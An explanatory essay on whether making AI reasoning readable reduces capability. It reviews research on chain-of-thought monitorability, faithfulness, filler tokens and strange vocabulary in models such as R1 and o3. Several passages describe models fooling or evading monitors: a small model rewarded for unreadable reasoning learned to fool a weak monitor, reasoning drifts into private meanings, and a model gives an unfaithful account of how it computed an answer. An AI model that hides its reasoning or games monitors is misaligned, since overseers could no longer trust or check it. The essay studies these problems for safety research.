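# Does requiring AI systems to explain themselves in plain human terms cost them capability?

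## What counts as an explanation, and how would a cost show up?

The AI systems that now solve the hardest problems in mathematics and programming are language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Many researchers and some developers want that reasoning to stay in plain human terms, so that a person or a simpler program can follow it and notice when something has gone wrong. This requirement limits what developers may build or reward. Whether it also makes the systems less capable depends on exactly what is required and how the loss is measured.

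A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text so far and starts again. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so the number of tokens is a fair first measure of the computation that goes into an answer. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. At first, people got one by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question, which also tended to improve the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought by default.

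*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such training run. The model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them by comparing the final result with the known answer in mathematics, or by running the code against test cases in programming. Each attempt's "advantage" was its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training made above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. A second reward, of equal weight, checked only that the reasoning was between the right tags. This is outcome-based reinforcement learning, so a correct attempt full of nonsense steps receives the same reward as one with a clean derivation. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew much longer and were hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese, and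 nothing in the reward discouraged this.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares text written under this kind of training to a network's activations, the internal numbers that pass from one layer to the next, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a good final answer. The text may therefore contain things that the model's public answers would never show, which makes it worth reading. It may also drift away from English, since the reward doesn't require English.

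### Four different demands

Asking a model to "explain itself" can mean at least four things, and a model can meet some of them while failing others.

One demand is that a model's reasoning pass through text. Current models mostly meet it on hard problems because of how they are built. Korbak and colleagues point out that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the tokens the model has written. A long enough series of steps therefore has to use that text as working memory. A network that fed its internal numbers back into itself could reason without writing text, so this demand restricts how the network is designed, regardless of how the text is worded.

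Reasoning written out as text can still be hard to read. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow a text, and R1-Zero's mixing of languages lowers it for most readers. At the extreme, a model could give ordinary words private meanings that nobody can decode, though Korbak and colleagues think the habits models learn from human text make this less likely.

A readable explanation may still be a false account of what happened. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what actually determined the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced the calculations inside Claude as it added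 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is easy to follow but is not the method the network had used.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any summary of a calculation leaves something out, and they want researchers to measure how faithful a method's explanations are instead of passing or failing the method.

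The last demand is that a checker be able to tell whether the answer is right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) split this into two conditions: the checker accepts correct solutions from a helpful model (completeness) and rejects incorrect ones, even those a model has written to fool it (soundness). How the model found the solution does not matter. Claude's account of carrying the 1 does well here, because a reader who follows it can confirm that the sum is 95. Confusingly, Kirchner and colleagues use "legibility" for this whole property of being clear and easy to check, and their "legibility tax" is the accuracy a model gives up for it.

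An explanation that is easy to follow can still be hard to check. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave three AI judges a model's analysis of some code, along with the code itself and a reference answer. According to the analysis, stray null characters would make the program write past the end of its memory. All three judges accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions in question all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen that way.

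The property that matters most to people who watch models for misconduct is monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what the observer can see. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable when a given kind of monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline would on new cases, so a text may be monitorable for a strong monitor but not a weak one. A chain of thought doesn't have to be completely faithful for monitoring to work. If it omits half the reasoning but mentions the plan to cheat, an observer can still catch the cheating.

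Evidence of faithfulness is not sufficient either. In the same study of code analysis, Li and colleagues suppressed an internal signal associated with a reasoning step the model had written. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is borderline evidence (p = 0.051) that the signal associated with the written step helped determine the verdict. The AI judges still graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% they would have scored by marking every one "correct".

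Faithfulness and monitorability also call for different tests. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness by checking whether a reader of the chain of thought can predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question. It tests monitorability by checking whether a reader can spot an outside influence that changed the answer.

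### Four ways to pay

The most familiar loss of capability is lower accuracy at equal computation, where two versions of a model write about the same number of tokens but the one required to explain itself in plain terms gets fewer answers right.

Developers can often recover the lost accuracy by letting the restricted model write more, and the cost can then be measured as the extra tokens needed for equal accuracy. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, recommended this measure for safety requirements in general because it converts easily into money. If a model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match an unrestricted model, the tax is 100% on every question.

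Readable models can take more work to train, and test scores do not measure that work. To get a more readable model than R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI trained a separate one, R1, from the same base model. For R1 it collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, added a reward for staying in one language and ran several stages of training, where R1-Zero had needed one. Some of the extra stages also served other purposes, such as better general writing. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found a similar burden in older kinds of machine learning. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, they compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which search for the sparsest possible model take significantly longer to train. Developers mostly have to do this kind of extra work only once. Leike put the development cost of InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow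 instructions, at very roughly 5 to 20% of that of GPT-3, the model it was built on, and thought that most of the effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

A loss of capability is hardest to see when a developer leaves a better design unused. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with a new architecture if nobody can monitor its reasoning, and that they might return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. A company that follows this advice may give up a more capable system. It will never learn how well the system it didn't build would have scored, so outsiders can only guess at the loss from small prototypes.

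An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A base model solves 50% of a set of problems. Training that rewards only correct answers raises that to 80%, while the same training plus a rule that the reasoning stay in plain English raises it to 76%. Both trained models write 1,000 tokens per problem, and the restricted one reaches 80% when allowed 1,500.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Cost |
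|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points | 80 − 76 | 4 points |
| Share of the gain from training | 4 ÷ (80 − 50) | 13% |
| Wrong answers | 24 per hundred against 20 | 20% more |
| Tokens needed for 80% accuracy | 1,500 against 1,000 | 50% more |

All four rows describe the same pair of models, but a reader who saw "4 points" in one paper and "50% more computation" in another could easily think the papers disagreed. If the restricted model's score levelled off at 78% however much it wrote, no number of tokens would close the gap, and the last row would have no value. An easy test can also hide a loss of capability, because when both models score 99% there is hardly any room for a difference.

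Real results show the same spread. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 9.6% to 57.0% when it was trained for correctness alone, but only to 22.3% when it was trained for answers that were both correct and checkable. The difference is 34.7 points, or 73% of the gain from training for correctness alone. But the checkable version was still more than twice as accurate as the untrained model, and a paper that reported only that comparison would seem to have found a benefit.

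The share of capability lost also depends on how accurate the model was before training. Kim and Lee summarise an earlier result by Kirchner and colleagues as 60% accuracy when a model is trained to give checkable answers, against 80% when it is trained without that requirement. The 20-point difference would be two thirds of the gain from unrestricted training if the model started at 50%, but less than a third if it started at 10%.

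Studies differ in what they require of AI systems and in how they measure the effect. DeepSeek-AI reported that rewarding its model for using a consistent language caused only a "slight degradation" in performance. That result measures accuracy and covers one aspect of readability. It doesn't include the extra stages of training or show whether the more readable text was true.

### The older argument about interpretable models

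Researchers had a version of this dispute long before reasoning models existed, mostly over programs that predict an outcome from a table of data. The common belief was that a model simple enough to understand must be less accurate, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, still presents the two qualities as tending in opposite directions. DARPA, the American defence research agency, drew this trade-off as a smooth curve when it launched its explainable AI programme. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) that the curve had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She called the necessary trade-off a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity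 grid, the algorithms' results differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the understandable ones helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. She also cited a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes, yet predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that needs more than 130 inputs. Other results are less favourable to her. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the interpretable model performs slightly worse than the black box, scoring 0.900 against 0.917 on AUC, a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

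Neither side of that argument settles the question for language models. The old belief is about simple models versus complex ones, but a rule about the chain of thought restricts only what the network writes and leaves its size and complexity unchanged. Rudin's case depends on data with meaningful columns, and nobody has a short list of rules that proves theorems or repairs software. She does argue that some forms of interpretability don't reduce performance in image recognition, where deep networks have a large advantage, but that argument is still about the structure of the model.

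Her interpretable models also have a guarantee that a chain of thought lacks. A three-rule model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe it. A chain of thought is the output of a black box and may be false even if it reads clearly. Jacovi and Goldberg want the guarantee tested like any other claim, even for models that their designers call inherently interpretable.

The largest difference is that a reasoning model uses its chain of thought to reach the answer, while a table of rules derived from a finished model adds nothing to that model's accuracy. Requiring a model to write out its reasoning could therefore raise its capability on some problems, even if requiring that reasoning to be readable or truthful lowers it on others.

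## Why does writing out its reasoning help a model?

On hard mathematics, most of a reasoning model's accuracy depends on the text it writes before answering. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, let four open models finish their chains of thought, then replaced the text with meaningless filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 82 points for the largest model on AIME 2024. The models still solved 13 to 33% of MATH-500, so some of those problems don't need a chain of thought. Models trained to answer directly might do somewhat better, since all four of these had learned to rely on a chain of thought.

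Writing out its reasoning lets a model carry out more consecutive steps of computation than a single pass allows. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is fixed when the model is designed. At each position in the text, a layer can use what the layer below computed there and at earlier positions. Information therefore moves up one layer at a time, so the number of layers limits how many consecutive steps fit in one pass. A longer question gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. But each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so writing a thousand tokens allows a thousand passes, each building on the last.

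### Five cups and forty swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time, forty times. A model that writes down the order after each swap begins like this:

| Swap | Positions swapped | Order written down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | B C E D A |

To write the line for swap 3, the model needs only the line before it and the third instruction. It repeats this small step forty times, writing about 200 letters, and copies the last line as its answer. An error in one line carries over to the lines after it. A model that gets each line right 99% of the time and never checks its work will finish with the correct order about two-thirds of the time.

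A model that must answer at once has to work out the final order in one pass, but it can work on many swaps in parallel. It can combine swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it also combines 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. Forty swaps become twenty rearrangements, then ten, five, three, two and one, which takes six rounds. Eighty swaps need seven. A finished model has a fixed number of layers, and nobody knows a method for five cups that keeps the number of rounds fixed as the list of swaps grows.

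He and colleagues measured how many steps small networks can follow. They trained the networks from scratch to track rearrangements of five objects, giving them the correct running result at every step during training. Without a chain of thought, a two-layer network could follow about 8 steps, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. An eight-layer network specialised in the task can therefore track forty swaps in a single pass. With a chain of thought, a four-layer network got every answer right at every length they tried, up to 128 steps.

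General-purpose models are far worse at this. The same researchers gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, a verbal version of the problem involving a series of rotations of an object with sixty possible orientations. When the model wrote out a chain of thought, it correctly identified the final orientation in 62% of cases after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without one, it never scored above 3%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

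### What the theorems cover

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on how many tokens it may write before answering. The top row of this table comes from earlier work, some of it their own.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most, problems that take a fixed number of rounds however long the input is, with plenty of simple work side by side in each round |
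| A few, growing with the logarithm of the input's length | Slightly more at best; the two researchers knew of no concrete problem where this helps |
| In proportion to the input's length | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do as it reads the input once, such as following five cups through any number of swaps |
| A fixed power of the input's length, such as its square | With a high enough power, any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input's length |

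The proof for the lower rows shows how to build a transformer that imitates a simple computer, writing one token for each step the computer takes.

These results assume that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. To show what a chain of thought makes possible, Merrill and Sabharwal also used an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a layer uses information from other positions in the text, and slightly changed how the network rescales its internal numbers. Their limits on what transformers can do hold without those changes. The claim that no transformer can follow the cups through any number of swaps without writing out steps depends on an unproved conjecture about computational complexity that most theorists accept. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that with five or more objects,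 the task becomes as hard as any other in a large family of problems about tracking a changing state.

A proof that some transformer can solve a problem doesn't mean that training will produce one that does. In one study, networks trained to write out only some of the running results all did no better than guessing. A single pass through the network can combine at least two steps, so these networks probably had the capacity to combine steps but did not learn to.

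The same team proved a limit that applies to any transformer, however it was trained. If someone replaces the chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, the model can do no better than the best procedure with a fixed number of passes. The proof concerns what happens as inputs grow, so it doesn't establish how many steps a particular large model can manage without writing them out. That number has been rising, which matters in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra.

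### Dots in place of words

Writing a chain of thought also gives the model more positions to compute on, whatever the words are. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether those extra positions help on their own. They trained a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on two artificial tasks, and had it produce a row of dots where the reasoning would normally go.

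In the 3SUM task, the model sees a list of short strings of digits and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three work because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. With six strings, the model learned the task with or without filler dots. With twelve, it scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them, despite training five times as long without them. In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts pairs that add up to zero, but is told only at the end of the question how the digits have been shifted. It scored 95.1% with written reasoning, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

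Dots can help with 3SUM because each pair of items can be checked without knowing the result for any other pair. The position of each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check all the pairs at once for a matching third item.

The model needed unusual training to learn this. Half of its training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written reasoning that listed the pairs in a fixed order, so that each pair could be worked out independently. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, it stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When they used more natural written reasoning, where each step depends on the result of the previous one, the model failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, it scored nearly as well with a tenth of the dots. Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from filler, which fits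 with how hard the skill was to teach.

Some newer models benefit from filler without any such training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer and tested large open models that were not allowed to reason in words:

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact, such as the age at which Mozart died | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
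| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Solve a short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a short system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also improved, from 31% to 46% on the equations. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on a task about letters in names but nothing on addition, so not every large model has the ability. To check that the model was using the filler, Brauer and colleagues copied the network's internal state at the dots from one question into another. This made the first question's answer much more likely, though the model switched to that answer in only 13% of cases on the task with one fact.

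These gains are consistent with the theorems because every problem in the table needs only a few consecutive steps. When the researchers looked inside DeepSeek V3 as it solved the equations, the filler computation resembled the ordinary single pass spread over more positions. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. It helps little on problems that need a long series of steps, where the content of the text matters as well as its length. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of the small networks trained on five objects with filler, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. The open reasoning models lost most of their accuracy on competition mathematics after the same replacement.

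### Tasks that gain little or lose

Many questions don't call for a long series of steps. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. On average, a chain of thought added 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to physics, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

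They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out by having the models first write a plan as a short program. Models that then answered without writing out the steps usually got only part of the gain from a chain of thought. Running the plan in ordinary software worked better than having the model work through it in text. These results support the view that a chain of thought serves as working memory for calculation.

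The results of that study have held up fairly well, even though its models were not trained to reason at length. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a test on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission exam, Claude Opus 4 gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning and 0.2 on reading comprehension from writing a chain of thought. The gains were small partly because the model was already very accurate without one. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 subject areas where reasoning brings little or no gain, mostly simple factual questions. But reasoning can also help outside mathematics. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that it helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when models had to distinguish many fine shades of emotion, while results on simpler judgements of positive or negative feeling were mixed.

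Written reasoning can also make a model worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first, where guessing would get 50%. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94%. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models differ and the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. Reasoning also made all six vision models tested worse at recognising faces, and models took longer to learn labels that had exceptions to an obvious rule. Effects on the other three tasks were mixed, and reasoning generally helped models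 spot logical contradictions, although it makes people worse at this.

Later work confirms that this can happen but not that it happens reliably. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models consistently did better answering directly when they had to pick up a pattern from examples. In their reasoning, the models often described the pattern wrongly but sometimes still gave the right answer. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual letters. Given one example to follow, Qwen3.6-27B scored 90% without reasoning and 82% with it, but Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Liu and colleagues' explanation to tests of social bias and reported that the explanation has important limits.

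For these tasks, requiring a model to reason in words directly lowers its accuracy. A developer can avoid this by letting the model answer immediately, but then there is no chain of thought to read.

### What the text has to contain

For problems that need many consecutive steps, He and colleagues argue that training can shorten a chain of thought by removing repetition and steps that don't build on earlier ones, but that cutting further reduces accuracy. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep some written reasoning as long as text is the only way to carry results from one pass to the next.

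The argument barely restricts how the text reads. "None of this requires the chain to be faithful or human-readable," He and colleagues write of their theorems. When they shuffled the sentences in finished chains of thought, accuracy changed by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens hurt accuracy as much as deleting the text. But a finished chain usually includes a sentence that states the answer, so this test shows only that the model can find that sentence. A model might still need orderly prose to work out the answer.

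The model could track the cups without writing its reasoning in plain human terms. Five cups have 120 possible orders, and the model could give each order its own symbol. It would then write 40 symbols instead of 200 letters, and each pass would still have all the information it needed for the next swap. A person without the key could not tell where any of the cups were.

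## Does reasoning that people cannot read work better?

A private code for the cups would work as well for a model as plain letters do, and some trained models do write text that looks like a code. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) gave 14 models graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek, QwQ and Qwen3 235B from Alibaba, and six versions of Claude. Jose counted the other four as non-reasoning models, although two had learned to imitate R1's output. GPT-4o scored each chain of thought for illegibility, and Jose found text that scored above 5 hard to monitor.

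Every reasoning model Jose tested, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote reasoning that made no sense. Near the end of a chemistry problem, R1 wrote "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". The final responses were still coherent. The reasoning usually began clearly and got worse as it went on, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning even after Jose adjusted for length. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote like this, so Jose suspected that outcome-based reinforcement learning was the cause. If the strange text appears on hard problems because it helps there, requiring readable reasoning would reduce accuracy most on the problems that matter most.

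### A badly configured server

Much of the evidence about R1 has since collapsed. R1 is an open model that many companies host, and Jose had reached it through a host called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran his code with a different host, Novita, and reported the results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*:

| R1's results | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
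| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Answers fully correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Answers incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gap in accuracy was widest where the original text was hardest to read. On questions whose chains had averaged 7 or more, 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the Novita answers to the same questions. Both hosts seem to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference. Most likely, Targon had set the model up incorrectly, which caused both the nonsense and the extra wrong answers.

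*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes another failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result. The worst reasoning chain in that rerun scored 5, and it was long and repetitive but understandable chemistry. The scoring was also unreliable. AI graders given the same instructions gave different scores, and GPT-4o marked chains down for switching languages even when the sentences made sense.

Jose accepted nostalgebraist's criticism. He replied that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the results for the Qwen models, which include QwQ, depended less on the host, but he wasn't confident.

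### Two results from QwQ

Jose's two main tests of whether the strange text is useful both used QwQ, so the problem with R1 doesn't directly refute them.

In one test, Jose cut each chain of thought where it became illegible (a score of 6 or more) and made QwQ answer immediately from what was left. He reports that accuracy fell by 53%. This is almost certainly a relative fall, for example from 40% to 19%, since even R1 gets only about 40% of these questions fully right. In the other test, QwQ attempted each of 100 questions 100 times, and Jose checked whether the more legible attempts at a question succeeded more often. On average they didn't, with a correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

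The cut that led to the 53% fall removed readable reasoning as well as nonsense, so the fall doesn't prove that the unreadable text was useful. Suppose a model is adding 17, 25, 38 and 41. It writes "17 + 25 = 42", two meaningless words, "42 + 38 = 80", two more meaningless words, and then "80 + 41 = 121". If someone cuts the text at the first meaningless word, the model has only 42 and no room to finish the sum. It will probably get the answer wrong, even if the meaningless words contributed nothing. Jose got similar results when he repeated the test with pieces of 500 characters instead of 5,000, but he still discarded everything after the first unreadable piece. Deleting readable reasoning also greatly reduces performance, as He and colleagues found when they replaced whole chains with filler.

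A better test would be to remove only the words that seem meaningless, train the model on the remaining text and measure how much accuracy it loses. One critic gave a 90% chance that the loss would be at most 3%. Jose, who had not run the experiment, expected a larger loss for very strange text, because even capable models struggle to tell which words matter.

The comparison of repeated attempts tests more directly whether unreadable reasoning works better, because it uses readable and unreadable attempts at the same problem. However, a model may lapse into nonsense because an attempt is already going badly, which would hide a real benefit of unreadable reasoning. Taken at face value, the two results together suggest that the later part of a chain helps the model reach the right answer, and helps about equally whether or not people can read it. If so, a developer could insist on readable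 text without losing much accuracy.

### Code, accident or leftover

Jose considered three explanations for the strange text. One is that the models had learned a hidden code that packs in more information than English or expresses ideas that are hard to put into English. Jose thought this unlikely. If they had, unreadable attempts should have succeeded more often than readable ones, but they didn't. The Claude models' reasoning also stayed readable, even though they were among the most capable models available at the time.

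Another explanation is that training damaged the models, so they sometimes produce noise. Jose rejected the strong form of this idea because cutting the noise hurt accuracy. That reason is weaker than it looked, since the cut also removed useful steps. For R1, the rerun suggests that the fault was in the server.

Jose preferred a third explanation, that the odd words are leftovers from training. Outcome-based training reinforces every token in a successful attempt, including any that happened to appear next to a good step. The model may then come to depend on those tokens as a cue for the next step, or use the extra passes through the network that they provide, as some models do with filler dots. If so, the model relies on the tokens, but they work no better than clear prose, and training could remove them with little loss of capability.

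In small experiments for *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), researchers trained models distilled from R1 on mathematics. Several set-ups produced high accuracy alongside nonsensical tokens, especially when the model sampled at a high temperature, which makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. These tokens seem more likely to be a by-product of training than a code the model uses to reason, because high temperature puts random tokens into successful attempts, which training then reinforces.

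### The vocabulary of o3

The longest argument about unreadable reasoning concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI doesn't show the public its models' chains of thought, but it has let outside testers publish samples. One passage from o3 reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". A faulty server is a poor explanation here, because o3 keeps returning to the same small set of words, whereas the damaged R1 produced nearly random strings. In some tests, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text.

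*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), published on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, lists six possible causes of the strange wording in models' reasoning. Only one, the development of a new and better language, would mean that requiring readable reasoning reduces capability. Such a language might begin with ordinary words taking on special meanings. For example, o3's reasoning uses "watchers" to refer to people who might be reading it. If the odd words carry meaning like this, removing them should badly hurt performance, but if they are accidental by-products of training, removing them should do little or no harm. Meaningful words should also follow the same statistical pattern of frequencies as words in human languages.

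A third possibility on 1a3orn's list is that the words help the model escape repetitive reasoning by pushing that reasoning further back in the text. In one sample, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane, then writes "Let's step back" and returns to the task. The remaining possibilities are deliberate concealment, natural drift and a conflict between tendencies in the model. Outsiders cannot run the removal test on o3 because they don't have its full chains of thought.

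The forum debate is mostly about whether o3 is typical. Jose and Bronson Schoen, who worked on the study that published many of the samples, think outcome-based training tends to produce strange text unless developers act against it. Commenting on 1a3orn's post, Schoen cited a Meta report on a coding model. Meta found that gibberish usually lowers the model's reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later if some successful attempts happen to contain it.

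Sceptics reply that o3 is an outlier. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek write their reasoning in much more ordinary English, and several are more capable than o3, which is hard to explain if strange language makes a model reason better. The other side answers that these companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look readable, directly or by starting from readable examples, and that outsiders cannot check. This is a fair objection to using the models as evidence of what happens by default, but it does little to show that readability reduces capability, since the models are very capable however they were trained.

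According to Schoen, the long repetitions came almost entirely from safety training that OpenAI applied to o3 after training it for capability. Before that stage, o3's vocabulary had already drifted and some words had acquired new meanings, but the model did not repeat itself in the same way. If Schoen is right, the most bizarre passages are poor evidence of what training for correct answers produces, and the milder drift is better evidence. Even the milder drift can make monitoring fail if the monitor interprets the words by their usual meanings.

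An informal test also suggests that o3 ignores some of the words. A user scattered words that o3 uses often through a request for a sudoku puzzle, and o3 carried out the request without mentioning them. When the user scattered random words instead, o3 mentioned them and they affected the result. This is weak evidence, because words in a request may not work like words in a model's own reasoning.

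Shorthand that looks efficient may not save tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a penalty on long reasoning, and the model's chains of thought lose verbs and spaces as they go on. In puzzles about animals, V3.2 shortens "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage of this shorthand took 92 tokens, but would have taken 89 with the names spelled out. The model seems to be imitating people's hurried notes in its training data, since a language that training had invented to save tokens would use fewer of them.

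### Rewarding a model for being unreadable

The evidence so far comes from models whose reasoning became strange by accident. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes a deliberate attempt to produce useful reasoning that people cannot read. The experimenter rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that did not look like mathematics or English.

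Claude 3.5 Haiku, acting as the monitor, rated each chain of thought on its mathematical content, language quality and ease of interpretation, and these ratings became an illegibility score from 0 to 1. An ordinary factorisation scored 0, a worked solution with most of its vowels missing scored 0.41 and a string of random characters scored 1. The monitor was easy to fool at first, so the experimenter gave it stricter instructions to find the lines most like normal mathematics and rate only those.

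Four runs combined correctness and illegibility in different ways. The rewards in this table follow from the formulas for text that is completely readable (0) or completely unreadable (1), in the right format:

| Run | Monitor | Readable, correct | Unreadable, wrong | Unreadable, correct | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | To put a block of nonsense before ordinary reasoning |
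| B | Strong | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | To write nearly the same useless text for every problem |
| C | Weak | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | To write unrelated words that don't help |
| D | Weak | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | To reason normally and repeat the last line many times |

Every run gave the largest reward for reasoning that was both unreadable and correct, but the model never found unreadable reasoning that helped it solve the problems. It either fooled the weak monitor or earned a smaller reward. Against the strong monitor, it was still failing after roughly 4,000 training steps and a billion generated tokens, ten times as long as it had needed to fool the weak one. Its accuracy with unreadable text stayed close to its accuracy with no reasoning. Even the longest of these runs fell far short of the accuracy reached after very short training with readable reasoning.

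The rewards help explain why the model got stuck. In run B, complete nonsense with a wrong answer earned three times the reward of a clear, correct solution, so training strongly pushed the model to abandon readable reasoning before it had a replacement. In run D, a wrong answer earned nothing, and the model kept the reasoning that already worked. To do better in either run, it would have had to move from English to a working code through small changes that each raised its reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model happens to produce, and this model apparently never produced a code that worked.

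An experiment on such a small model can show that a strong incentive to be unreadable isn't enough to produce useful unreadable reasoning, but it can't show that larger models would fail. One commenter guessed that useful codes would need a model between 10 and 1,000 times as large. The experimenter also warned that the training was small in scale, that other settings might have worked better, and that the scores came from training problems instead of fresh ones. The experiment didn't test whether a code, once learned, would work better than English, and a larger model that already knew one might use it well.

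### Short reasoning and weaker readers

Reasoning written in perfect English can still leave out steps that a reader needs. A strong model has less need to write down every step, and developers have a reason to reward short answers because every token costs money.

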